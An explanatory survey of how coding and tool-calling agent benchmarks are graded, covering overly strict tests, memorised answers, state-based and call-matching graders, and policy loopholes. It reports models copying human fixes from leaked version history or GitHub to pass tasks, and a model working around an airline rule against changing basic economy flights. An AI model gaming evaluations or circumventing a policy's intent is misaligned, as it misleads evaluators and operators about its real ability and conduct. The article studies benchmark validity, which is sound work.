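First, two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the task description and the tests. Each judges whether the tests would pass every correct fix by a competent developer who knows the project but has seen neither the tests nor the original fix. If both models think that some correct fix would fail, they flag the task. Aggarwal and Hu tried this on 206 tasks that had already been classified using human reviews and, in some cases, the results of other agents. The two models flagged 89 percent of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4 percent of the sound ones. These were fairly clear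 cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown. On the full benchmarks, the models flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of those in SWE-Bench Pro. They could not see the projects' code, so some of these flags may concern details that nearby code would have made clear.

In the second step, Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the requirement behind each flag on SWE-bench Verified, for example by accepting any clear error message instead of one exact wording. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on the human patch. Aggarwal and Hu then reran 2,186 patches from the 30 leading agents. These patches had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, and 61 percent of them now passed.

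Some of that increase would happen with any test, because a looser test lets more code through. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29 percent of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. They read a few patches from each and found that in four of the tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had been right to reject them. The 61 percent therefore probably includes wrong patches too, and is best read as an upper limit.

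A more direct test is to write the correct solution that supposedly fails. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit that does this for SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. For each suspicious check, agents from two model families separately write a "witness", a patch that follows the task description but differs from the human patch in the disputed detail, and run the tests on it. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two families' ratings conflicted or were uncertain, each family also reviewed the other's witness and the two debated the case. This cleared 171 of the tasks, which suggests that a model's initial judgment that a test is unfair is often wrong in close cases.

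*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) kept the tests and added the missing requirements to the agent's instructions. In one task, a security scanner called vuls has to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Agents reported `Sample.app`, as the instructions implied, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent had solved the task before Dan and colleagues added an instruction to remove the extension. With that instruction, all five systems they tried solved it.

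Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Before the repair, every agent setup had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18. The sentences added to the instructions may not explain all of these successes, because Dan and colleagues also fixed faults in the grading software and some of the systems were new. Still, a few words about a file extension probably would not have helped so much if the agents had been unable to write the code.

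Adding requirements to a task can give away the solution. Dan and colleagues let their engineers state the behaviour that a test checks, but not how the human patch achieves it. A second engineer who had not seen the original task then had to solve the new version from the text alone. Unstated requirements were the main defect in 141 of the 731 tasks, and 22 of those could not be repaired because the tests checked incidental details of the developers' code. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the checks for leaked solutions and remaining flaws.

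### Do the rankings survive?

If strict tests lowered every agent's score by the same amount, the scores would be too low but the ranking would still be right. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, provides some evidence for this. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found defects of various kinds in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958.

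The results on SWE-bench Verified are less reassuring. If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as correct, 28 of the 30 leading agents would change rank, by up to ten places. The rank correlation between the original and new rankings, calculated from the scores that Aggarwal and Hu list, is about 0.87. Each agent would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, a spread of 27, while only 43 tasks separate the first agent from the thirtieth in the original ranking. JoyCode would gain 33 tasks and drop from 14th to 24th, while a simple agent harness with GPT-5.2 would gain 60 and climb from 23rd to 14th.

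As with the strengthened tests of Yu and colleagues, the rankings changed partly because the agents' scores were so close. All 30 were within nine points of each other.

A large lead in score therefore still means something, but the absolute score is a poor estimate of how many issues an agent can fix. OpenAI's conclusion is about frontier models, which mostly differ on the last few tasks, and it seems right for those models.

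### Why memorised solutions help most on strict tests

A strict test also gives an advantage to a model that has seen the answer. Suppose an agent writes a correct fix with probability c, and a correct fix matches the test's unstated details with probability m. Ignoring wrong patches that pass,

P(pass) = c × m

If the task description covers everything the test checks, m is 1. An agent with c = 0.9 then passes 90 percent of the time, and remembering the original fix can add at most 10 percentage points. If the test instead depends on an arbitrary function name and m is 0.1, the same agent passes 9 percent of the time. An agent that remembers the name could pass almost every time, although it is hardly any better at programming.

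OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model implemented it. This information came from Django's release notes. The benchmark itself may not have been in the model's training data, but the model had information about Django's development after the point at which the task begins, which the developer who wrote the original fix did not have.

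Scores have risen a lot since then. If the 97 percent that Vals AI listed for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026 comes from the original tests, the model failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. That would mean that OpenAI was too pessimistic about some of them, that the model is very good at guessing what the developers did, or that it had memorized what they did. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Aggarwal and Hu suggest prompting models for the unstated details with and without access to the project, which would help distinguish memory from inference.

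OpenAI also tested directly for memorised answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the human patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. A model judge rated how much specific information each model revealed, and in the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

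All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given a fragment of a task description, GPT-5.2 recalled a Django fix that stops a needless database query, including the exact condition the fix added. Given only a task's ID, Gemini recalled the correction to a pattern for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment that a fix in the Astropy library had deleted. This is weaker evidence, because the comment was in Astropy before the fix and the model could have known it from the old source code. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the probing worked on, and a model that reveals an answer under persistent questioning may not use it in an ordinary run. But together with the `edit_only` case, the probes make it hard to treat a pass on a strict test as a sign of skill. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete patch word for word.

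### Copying the fix from the project's history

Some of the project copies that SWE-bench and later SWE-Bench Pro gave to agents contained the version history from after the fix, so an agent could look up the fix without having to remember it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from that history.

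The firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, and the order of the agents changed. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Different tasks would change the order somewhat even if no agent cheated, so we can't infer from this how much copying had raised scores.

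Dan and colleagues have a better measure, from a model that fetched fixes over the internet. In 351 of the tasks it solved, the model copied the human solution word for word from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of those tasks, so it could apparently have solved about two thirds of them without copying. They also describe a separate repair of the benchmark, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, so chance explains little of the drop.

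Dan and colleagues now remove the later history and block all network access except to the model itself. Under these rules, Claude Opus 5 still solves 99.4 percent of their repaired tasks. However, the fixes are all older than the models, and blocking the network does not stop a model from using fixes it memorised during training.

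## Grading the final state of the environment

An agent that rebooks a flight or processes the return of a water bottle changes records instead of producing a program to test. A grader can check those records regardless of how the agent changed them, but someone has to specify which records count and what they should contain.

### Replaying the reference calls

τ-bench and its successors calculate the correct result by running a reference solution. Whoever writes a task also lists the calls that a correct agent would make, with all their arguments. Grading then works like this:

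1. The evaluation harness loads a fresh copy of the database, and the agent talks to the simulated customer and makes its calls on that copy.
2. When the conversation ends, the harness keeps the resulting database, sₙ.
3. The harness loads a second fresh copy and makes the reference calls b₁, …, bₘ on it. This produces the target state s*.
4. The harness compares the two databases. The run passes this check only if sₙ = s*.

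Keren and colleagues point out that many different trajectories can be correct under this method, as long as they end in the target state. Only write calls, not read calls, affect the comparison. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional deviation in a write call cut the odds of success by up to 92 percent on the airline tasks and up to 96 percent on the retail tasks. Part of this effect follows from the grading method, because the grader compares databases and a wrong write changes the database unless the agent undoes it.

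Comparing the entire final state can catch mistakes that the task writer never thought of. For example, an agent that returns the right bottle but also cancels somebody else's order will fail.

Any error in the reference calls becomes an error in the target state. Replaying the calls shows that they run, but not that they are what the policy requires. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems in their grading or specification. Princeton HAL also offers a cleaned version with the other 26. Some of the excluded tasks have the wrong passenger details or a value of the wrong type in the answer key, and some have reference calls that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling.

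When Keren and colleagues generate new tasks automatically, they check that an agent can reach the target end state. They give a second agent the reference calls in shuffled order with some arguments removed, and it has to get the missing information from the simulated customer. If it succeeds, the task is solvable, but other end states could still be just as good.

### Assertions about the result

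The alternative is to write down conditions that the final state must meet. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) does this for its telecom tasks, where the simulated customer has a phone with its own database and 30 tools. Each fault comes with three kinds of functions. In a simple case, one switches on airplane mode to create the fault, another switches it off to fix it, and a third asserts that the phone's service is connected. The software checks that the assertions hold after all the solution calls and not before. Combining such faults produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

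Only the assertions determine whether a telecom run passes, so an agent can take any route to a working phone. But an agent would also pass if it restored the connection and changed something unrelated on the customer's account, unless an assertion covered that field.

AppWorld addresses this problem directly. *ProST* (2025), a study of small models trained on the benchmark, describes nine simulated apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, and 750 tasks whose hand-written assertions examine the final database. AppWorld's assertions also check for collateral damage, meaning changes that the task did not call for. Applied to the return in the invented shop, such a grader might require that

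- the right item is marked as returned,
- the refund goes to the right card,
- the customer has received exactly one confirmation email, and
- nothing else differs from the starting state, apart from fields that the author has exempted.

The last condition makes the grader almost as strict as a comparison of whole databases, but it lets the author decide what may vary.

Let G be the set of final states that count as doing the job, and A the set that the grader accepts. False fails are runs that end in G but outside A, and false passes are runs that end in A but outside G. A grader that compares the final state with that of a replayed reference accepts only the reference's state, s*, so A = {s*}. If s* is correct, this grader never passes a wrong final state, but it fails every run that ends in any other state in G. Assertions can accept all of G, but only if the person writing them works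 out what G contains.

Building an environment whose final state can be graded takes a lot of work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites AppWorld's own figures of about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 unit tests, written over 14 months.

### The five returns again

All five runs in the invented shop end with the same order record. Whether they pass depends on how much else the shop stores and the grader compares. Here the reference is run A, the emails follow a fixed template, and the log has no timestamps:

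| What the grader compares | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Order record and sent emails | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, plus a log of write calls | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| The same, plus a log of all calls | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Checking the log of write calls catches D, which returned the wrong item and then undid the return. If the shop sent an automatic notice for every return, D would already fail on the emails, because its customer would have received a confusing message about an item they wanted to keep. E passes every check because its script makes the same calls as A, and the shop logs each call separately.

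Run C refunded the money before checking who the customer was. A grader that compares the log of all calls fails C, but it also fails run B, which did nothing wrong, because it is comparing the paths the agents took. Without the log, B and C look identical, so an agent can break rules and still end in the correct state.

### Differences that should not matter

The results in the table depend on the emails following a fixed template and the records having no timestamps. If the agents wrote their own emails and the grader compared the text exactly, every run except A would fail, since no two agents would use the same words. If the records had timestamps, even a repeat of run A would fail. Comparing whole databases therefore requires removing or standardising fields such as times, generated ID numbers and free text.

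Some unimportant differences are harder to anticipate. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, describes an airline task in which a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a nonstop flight. The reference solution first upgrades the ticket to economy without changing the flights, then changes the flights in a second call. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each did both in a single call in one of their runs. Cao reports that these runs reached the same final state as the reference but scored zero.

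If the stored records had been identical, the database comparison would have passed these runs. Cao doesn't say what differed, but a payment history with one charge instead of two would be enough to fail them. The zeros may also be correct. The policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, and the single call arguably does that, while the two-call version changes them only after the upgrade.

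### When the right answer is to change nothing

An agent that does nothing reaches the target state on any task where it should refuse the request. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the silent agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks this way, but only 6.0 percent of the retail tasks. An agent that printed all the data passed slightly more, 40 percent and 9.6 percent, because some tasks require text as short as "4", which appears in any large data dump.

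Repeating the tasks doesn't expose these agents. Real agents usually score lower when they have to succeed several times in a row, but the silent agent does the same thing every time, so it still scores 38 percent.

The simplest precaution is to run an agent that does nothing before publishing a benchmark and report its score next to the others. It also helps to include, as Anthropic's guide advises, both cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. For example, if customers with refundable and non-refundable tickets make the same request, an agent that never acts can pass only one of the tasks.

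### When the policy allows more than one answer

Comparing databases assumes that the policy and the customer's request lead to a single correct state. Barres and colleagues note that the instructions for τ-bench's simulated customers are written to ensure this. Cao examined whether the policies allow other correct states.

Cao read the airline and retail policies clause by clause before looking at any runs, and found 17 gaps, ambiguities or contradictions. Cao then examined 1,968 runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four trials per model on each task. Five of the 17 affected the results on seven of the 50 airline tasks, and none affected the retail tasks.

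Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, revised many tasks for the benchmark's third version. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) credits much of this to an audit by Amazon and to corrections from outside contributors, including Anthropic. Cao compared the task files and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed, including all seven with loopholes:

| Task | Disputed point | Original answer | Passes in 12 runs | Change in τ³-bench |
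|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Can a delayed customer get a certificate without changing or cancelling the booking? | Yes, $50 | 1 | No certificate |
| 27 | The same | Yes, $150 | 0 | No certificate |
| 5 | Should the agent offer compensation to a business-class customer who has not clearly asked for a change? | No | 9 | Customer does not want a change |
| 13 | Can the agent cancel and rebook where it may not modify? | No | 9 | Customer refuses a new booking |
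| 29 | The same | Modify the booking directly | 5 | Cancel and rebook |
| 32 | Can the agent upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flights? | Yes | 1 | Customer asks for this |
| 45 | The same | No | 6 | Customer refuses an upgrade |

The dispute over certificates comes from a sentence that lets the agent offer one "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The original answer key treats the change as optional. In one run on Task 27, GPT-5 treated it as a condition, so it changed the customer's flights and then issued a $150 certificate. It made every reference call, according to the benchmark's record, but scored zero because the flight change was not in the target database.

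*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same sentence in the opposite way to τ³-bench. It studies whether agents can learn what a badly written policy was supposed to mean, so it treats the original answer key as the true requirement. Its clarified policy allows a customer to get compensation for a delay without wanting to change anything. In τ³-bench, the agent should give that customer nothing, so the same behavior would be correct in only one of the two.

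Tasks 32 and 45 depend on another pair of sentences in the policy. Basic economy flights "cannot be modified", but all reservations "can change cabin without changing the flights". The policy doesn't specify whether a ticket still counts as basic economy after an upgrade. The original answer key allows upgrading and then changing the flights in Task 32, but requires the agent to refuse everything in Task 45.

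Sierra kept these opposite answers but changed what the customers want. The customer in Task 32 now explicitly asks for the upgrade, and the one in Task 45 refuses it under all circumstances. Cao considers this a contradiction, but I think that overstates the problem, because both revised tasks fit the rule that the agent may use the upgrade if the customer asks for it. Cao even proposes a similar rule. The stronger complaint is that Sierra did not add the rule to the policy, which is identical in the two versions. A new task with a customer who has no firm view on upgrades would bring the ambiguity back.

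### How much the loopholes distort the scores

The models passed 37 percent of runs on the seven affected tasks and 51 percent on the rest. GPT-5 had the largest gap, passing 32.1 percent on the affected tasks and 64.5 percent on the others, while the other two models each did about five points worse on the affected tasks. Cao argues that difficulty can't explain this, because harder tasks should lower the strongest model's pass rate least. Without the seven tasks, GPT-5's overall score rises from 60.0 to 64.5 percent, and its lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

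The individual cases are better evidence than the percentages, which come from only 28 runs per model on the affected tasks. Many of the failures also have ordinary causes. Seven of Kimi's 16 failed runs ended in tool errors or missing data, and Mistral failed Task 45 three times by stating a restriction correctly and then violating it. Cao also confirmed loopholes only on tasks where at least one run had failed, and selecting tasks this way automatically lowers the average for the affected tasks.

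One of these cases became well known through Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model found two ways around the ban on changing basic economy flights. It either cancelled and rebooked, or upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flights. One customer had had a death in the family, and the model called the situation "heartbreaking" in its reasoning. The answer key required a refusal, so the model failed.

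Anthropic's guide describes one such solution as better for the user, which seems right, since the customer got the flight they needed. But the system card says the model reached an outcome the policy was designed to prevent, and calls this a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. When Anthropic changed the policy to say it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the workaround. The failure therefore mostly reflected how the airline's rule was written, and a real airline could have fixed it by adding a similar sentence.

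Anthropic then corrected the airline tasks, fixing these loopholes along with other faults:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

A footnote in the same document gives 67.9 percent for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. The original tasks show no difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but Opus 4.5 scores ten points higher on the corrected ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it sent the corrections to Sierra, where others could inspect them. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

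Benchmark developers can deal with a loophole by clarifying the policy, which also covers future tasks, or by building the rule into the tools. They can also accept more than one final state, as Cao recommends for policies that are really open. For Task 2, that would mean accepting both an unchanged database and one with a $50 certificate. The retail policy has gaps too, but the agents never got the chance to act on a different reading of it, because the retail tools check more of the rules and modifying an order changes its status, which prevents most further changes.

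Task 44 has a wrong answer key rather than a loophole. The insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, but the reference solution cancels flights for other reasons. Cao excludes this task because no reading of the policy supports that answer. The task needs a new answer key, since accepting a second final state would still leave the wrong one accepted.

### Checks that cover only part of the task

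A grader may check the wrong thing even when the policy is clear. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a system applies written rules to particular cases.

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, has a task in which the agent must tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget is large enough. Xiao and Cai sent the managers constructed replies through the benchmark's own chats and ran the official grader. Replies with a changed total lost credit, but replies with the correct total got full credit even if they left out the budget decision or gave the wrong one. A manager who received a reply with a missing or wrong decision could approve a purchase the company can't afford, and the records the grader checks wouldn't show it.

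In another task from the same benchmark, the grader counts correct password records without checking that they belong to different users, so an agent can pass the check on the file by repeating one valid record. In WorkArena++, which tests agents on workplace software, one scheduling task allows at most an hour between consecutive requests, but the grader allows 24 hours and accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap.

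Xiao and Cai constructed these states themselves, so the tests prove that the graders have the faults but not that any agent has benefited from them.

The reference answers in RuleArena Tax, which asks how much tax someone owes, also contained errors. On one line of the tax form, a negative result must be entered as zero. In one case, the benchmark's program kept the negative result of 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090 and calculated a refund of $387 instead of a payment of $703. Correcting this line changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Rerunning the reference program would not have revealed the error, because it would have produced the same wrong number. Similarly, replaying reference actions to rebuild a target database would reproduce any error in those actions.

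The largest effect came from a trivial bug. For a set of tax questions in LegalBench, the scorer deletes decimal points before reading the number, so it reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejects the answer. Fixing this and rescoring the same responses raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. A near-zero score may therefore result from a scoring bug rather than the model's answers. Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks deliberately and often examined only selected cases, so their audit doesn't measure how common such errors are.

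### Inferring the state when there is no database

All these methods need an environment that the evaluator can copy, reset and inspect. A company whose agent works with a dozen internal services may not have one. Chuang and colleagues at PayPal replace the database with a language model's estimate of what it would contain, which they call a proxy state.

Each of the 208 scenarios specifies the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, the starting state, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. Language models play the customer and simulate the tools. After every tool call, another model reads the whole record so far and writes down the current state, called the proxy state. If the agent adds $100 to an account balance and the tool reports success, the balance in the proxy state should rise by $100. At the end, a model judge compares the proxy state and the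 conversation with the scenario and decides whether the agent reached the goal. If not, the judge also decides whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault.

The judge agreed with two human experts more than 90 percent of the time. A separate judge found that the simulated tools invented information in 1.33 percent of cases and the simulated customer did so in 0.67 percent. The model rankings are also plausible, since larger models score higher than smaller ones and GPT-5 scores higher as it reasons for longer.

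Ninety percent agreement with human experts is limited evidence that the judge is accurate. The best agent, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, reached the goal in 85.76 percent of its runs according to the judge. If that figure is right, a judge that passed every one of those runs would be correct about 86 percent of the time. More importantly, the experts, like the judge, had no database to check the record against. Their agreement shows only that the judge reads the record much as a person would. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not deterministic verification against the truth.

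A real database records every write, but the proxy state contains only what the model infers from the tool calls and their replies, so the grader misses any unexpected side effect that doesn't appear in a reply. This removes much of the protection AppWorld gets from checking that nothing else changed. By default, the same model plays the customer, simulates the tools, tracks the state and judges the result. If it is wrong about how a refund works, it can make the same mistake in all four roles, and the final comparison will show no inconsistency.

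## Matching tool calls against a reference run

A grader can also compare the agent's calls with the calls in a reference solution. This requires only a log and a list of correct calls, so nobody has to build a database or even a working copy of the tools. It could catch the error in run C, where the agent issued the refund before the identity check. The hard part is deciding when two calls match, and then when two series of calls match.

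### Comparing one call

The best-known benchmark of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, compare the structure of a call with a reference instead of running it, which lets them cover thousands of functions. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page prints one of the tasks. A user is playing a game in which the chance of rolling a six is 60 percent, and asks how likely it is to get exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A parser turns such a call into an abstract syntax tree, which keeps the content and drops the punctuation and spacing:

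```
calc_binomial_probability
├── n: 20
├── k: 5
└── p: 0.6
```

The grader then compares the tree with the reference. According to *bfcl guide*, an unofficial tutorial, it checks that the function name is right, all required arguments are present, there are no arguments the function doesn't have, the types fit, and the values match. The task's author can list several accepted values for each argument. According to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), list items must also be in the same order as in the reference, and if a task needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole task.

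A different call can give the same answer. Five sixes in 20 rolls means 15 rolls that are not sixes, so `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)` also returns about 0.13 percent. Two of its three values differ from the reference, so a tree comparison rejects it. (This task comes from a part of the benchmark that runs the calls and compares the results, which would accept both, apart from rounding.)

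Most disputes are more mundane. Suppose the reference is `Search_Hotel(city="New York", adults=1)`, the function assumes one adult if nobody specifies a number, and the task's author has listed "New York" and "New York City" as accepted values:

| The agent's call | Tree comparison | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `Search_Hotel(adults=1, city="New York")` | accepts | yes |
| `Search_Hotel(city="New York City", adults=1)` | accepts | yes |
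| `Search_Hotel(city="NYC", adults=1)` | rejects | yes |
| `Search_Hotel(city="New York")` | rejects, unless the author allowed for the omission | yes |
| `Search_Hotel(city="New York", adults=2)` | rejects | no |

The author can add "NYC" to the list, but has to think of every such variant in advance. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) requires numbers and other non-text values to match exactly, but uses a separate model to score how well each text argument agrees with the reference. This helps with city names but is risky for identifiers, because an order number with one wrong digit looks almost the same as the right one but refers to somebody else's order.

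*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) reports one score for choosing the right functions and argument names and another for matching the whole call exactly. The difference between them measures how much of the lost score comes from argument values that don't match the reference, though some of those values may still be correct.

Lists of accepted values also don't transfer well between benchmarks. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to route tool-calling requests among eight models, reports that the Berkeley checker is significantly biased on every other benchmark in the study. The study uses an improved tree comparison because running the calls would have required implementing all the functions.

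Some rejected calls really are wrong, but for reasons that have little to do with choosing a tool. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) gave models the tool descriptions and results in a more compact format than the usual JSON. Mistral-Small-24B's score on part of the Berkeley benchmark fell from 89 to 53 percent, even though it still wrote its calls in JSON. On another benchmark, the same change raised its score by 13 points.

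### Accepting calls that do the same thing

Zhong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ComplexFuncBench*, try to recognise equivalent calls without listing every variant. Their 1,000 travel tasks use 43 functions from Booking.com, and the average reference solution has about five calls in three steps, since an agent can make several calls at once. At each step, the grading goes like this:

1. The grader checks that each function exists, that the required arguments are present and that their types are right. If a call fails, the agent gets a specific error message and can try again.
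2. An embedding model turns the text of each remaining call, and of each reference call, into a list of numbers. The grader uses these to measure how similar every possible pair is.
3. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal assignment, pairs the agent's calls with reference calls so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It uses each reference call at most once.
4. The grader accepts a pair if the two calls are identical, if the tool gives the same response to both, or if GPT-4o judges them equivalent.
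5. For an accepted call, the agent receives the recorded response to the reference call. For a rejected one, it receives a general error message. Unmatched reference calls stay available at the next step.

In the hotel example, the call without `adults=1` passes because both searches return the same results, and "NYC" should pass because GPT-4o can match it to New York.

Comparing responses works for searches, but it would be dangerous for write calls. If the invented shop's return tool only replied "done", R and R′ would get the same response even though R′ returns the wrong item. Two searches that find nothing would also count as equivalent, whatever their queries were.

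The pairing can go wrong too, because the grader looks for the highest total similarity before it checks whether any calls are the same. Suppose the agent's call p₁ is an exact copy of the reference call g₁, and the similarities are as follows:

| | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| p₂ | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Pairing p₁ with g₁ and p₂ with g₂ gives a total of 1.50, while the other pairing gives 1.74. The algorithm therefore compares p₁ with g₂, and the grader may reject a call that appears word for word in the reference. Accepting identical calls before pairing the rest would avoid this.

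Even a grader that recognised every equivalent call would reject an agent that solved the task in a different way. Zhong and colleagues deal with this by removing the alternatives. Their annotators wrote the shortest solution, and if two functions could do the same job, they kept only one in the task. When a search for New York returned several location IDs, they deleted all but one from the response. This makes grading against a single reference fairer, but a real travel agent would have both functions and all of those IDs.

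Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, completed the most tasks, 61.0 percent, with 79.3 percent of its calls correct. GPT-4o got a slightly higher share of its calls right, 80.6 percent, but completed slightly fewer tasks, 60.5 percent. A single wrong call can make a task fail, so the completion rate also depends on how the errors are spread across tasks.

### Comparing a whole sequence

Suppose the reference has m calls and the run has n, and let k be the number of calls in the run that match a call in the reference, using each reference call at most once. These are the usual ways to compare the two sequences:

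- Exact match requires the same calls in the same order, with nothing added.
- In-order match requires the reference to be a subsequence of the run, which means that deleting some of the run's calls leaves exactly the reference.
- Any-order match requires the run to contain every reference call, in whatever order. Extra calls are allowed.
- Precision is k/n, the share of the run's calls that are in the reference.
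- Recall is k/m, the share of the reference calls that are in the run.
- Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the run into the reference.

For the five returns, with V O R M as the reference and only the script itself logged for E, the results are:

| Run | Calls | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
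| A | V O R M | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | O V R M | fail | fail | pass | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | O R V M | fail | fail | pass | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | V O R′ U R M | fail | pass | pass | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| E | one script | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In-order match passes D, which returned the wrong item along the way, but rejects B, which only looked at the order before verifying the customer. Any-order match passes B, but it also passes C, which broke the shop's one rule. B and C both have perfect precision and recall. B, C and D all have an edit distance of 2, so edit distance can't distinguish B's harmless swap from C's broken rule or D's corrected mistake.

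Some versions of edit distance count a swap of two neighbouring calls as one edit. That would put B at distance 1 and C at distance 2, but this improvement depends on the author having chosen A as the reference. If the reference were B, A and C would each be one swap away, though only one of those swaps is harmless.

E would pass everything if the shop logged each of the script's calls, so its score depends more on the logging than on the agent.

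LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, offers four similar modes in its agentevals package. The strict mode is close to exact match, and the superset mode is any-order match. The unordered mode also ignores order but allows no extra calls, so it rejects D and still passes C. The subset mode allows only calls that are in the reference but doesn't require all of them. LangChain recommends it for catching unnecessary calls, but used alone, it would pass an agent that verified the customer and then stopped.

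Scores between 0 and 1 allow partial credit, which Anthropic recommends for tasks with several components. It gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. Recall would give this agent partial credit, but it treats all calls as equally important. An agent that does V O M, and so confirms a return it never made, has a recall of 0.75. An agent that does O R M, and so refunds the money without checking the customer's identity, also has a recall of 0.75.

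Another approach keeps the run from diverging from the reference. Alkhouli and colleagues show the model the reference conversation up to a certain point and grade only its next call. Whether or not that call was right, they then give the model the correct call and its result, and grade the next one. The score for a chain of calls is the product of the individual scores, so four calls that each score 0.9 come to about 0.66. This locates errors precisely, since an early mistake can't carry over into later calls.

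It also means that the model never has to deal with its own mistakes, as real agents often do. When *Switchcraft* executed the calls in the Berkeley benchmark's multi-turn tasks and graded the state at the end of each turn, 12 to 45 percent of correct turns, depending on the model, included a failed call that the model recovered from.

### TRAJECT-Bench

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these measures to a larger set of tools. Its 1,228 tools cover ten areas, such as travel, finance and music, and the reference solutions to its tasks use from three to more than ten tools. In the parallel tasks, the calls don't depend on each other, so the reference is an unordered set. This is sensible because ten independent calls can be made in more than 3.6 million orders. In the sequential tasks, each call after the first uses something from an earlier result.

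Each parallel task has a simple and a hard version with the same reference solution. The simple version might ask the agent to sort hotels by review score, while the hard version asks for hotels "with good record", so the agent has to work out what that means.

The benchmark's exact match compares only the names of the tools. In the invented shop, a run V O R′ M that returned the wrong item and never corrected it would therefore pass. A separate score, called usage, checks the arguments. Inclusion is the share of reference tools that the agent called, so it corresponds to recall. A model judge also rates how well the calls would solve the task, and another compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer. These are the exact-match and answer scores for five of the ten models, in percent:

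| Model | Simple: tools | Simple: answer | Hard: tools | Hard: answer | Sequential: tools | Sequential: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 91.1 | 44.2 | 49.8 | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| Claude 4 | 84.6 | 90.5 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
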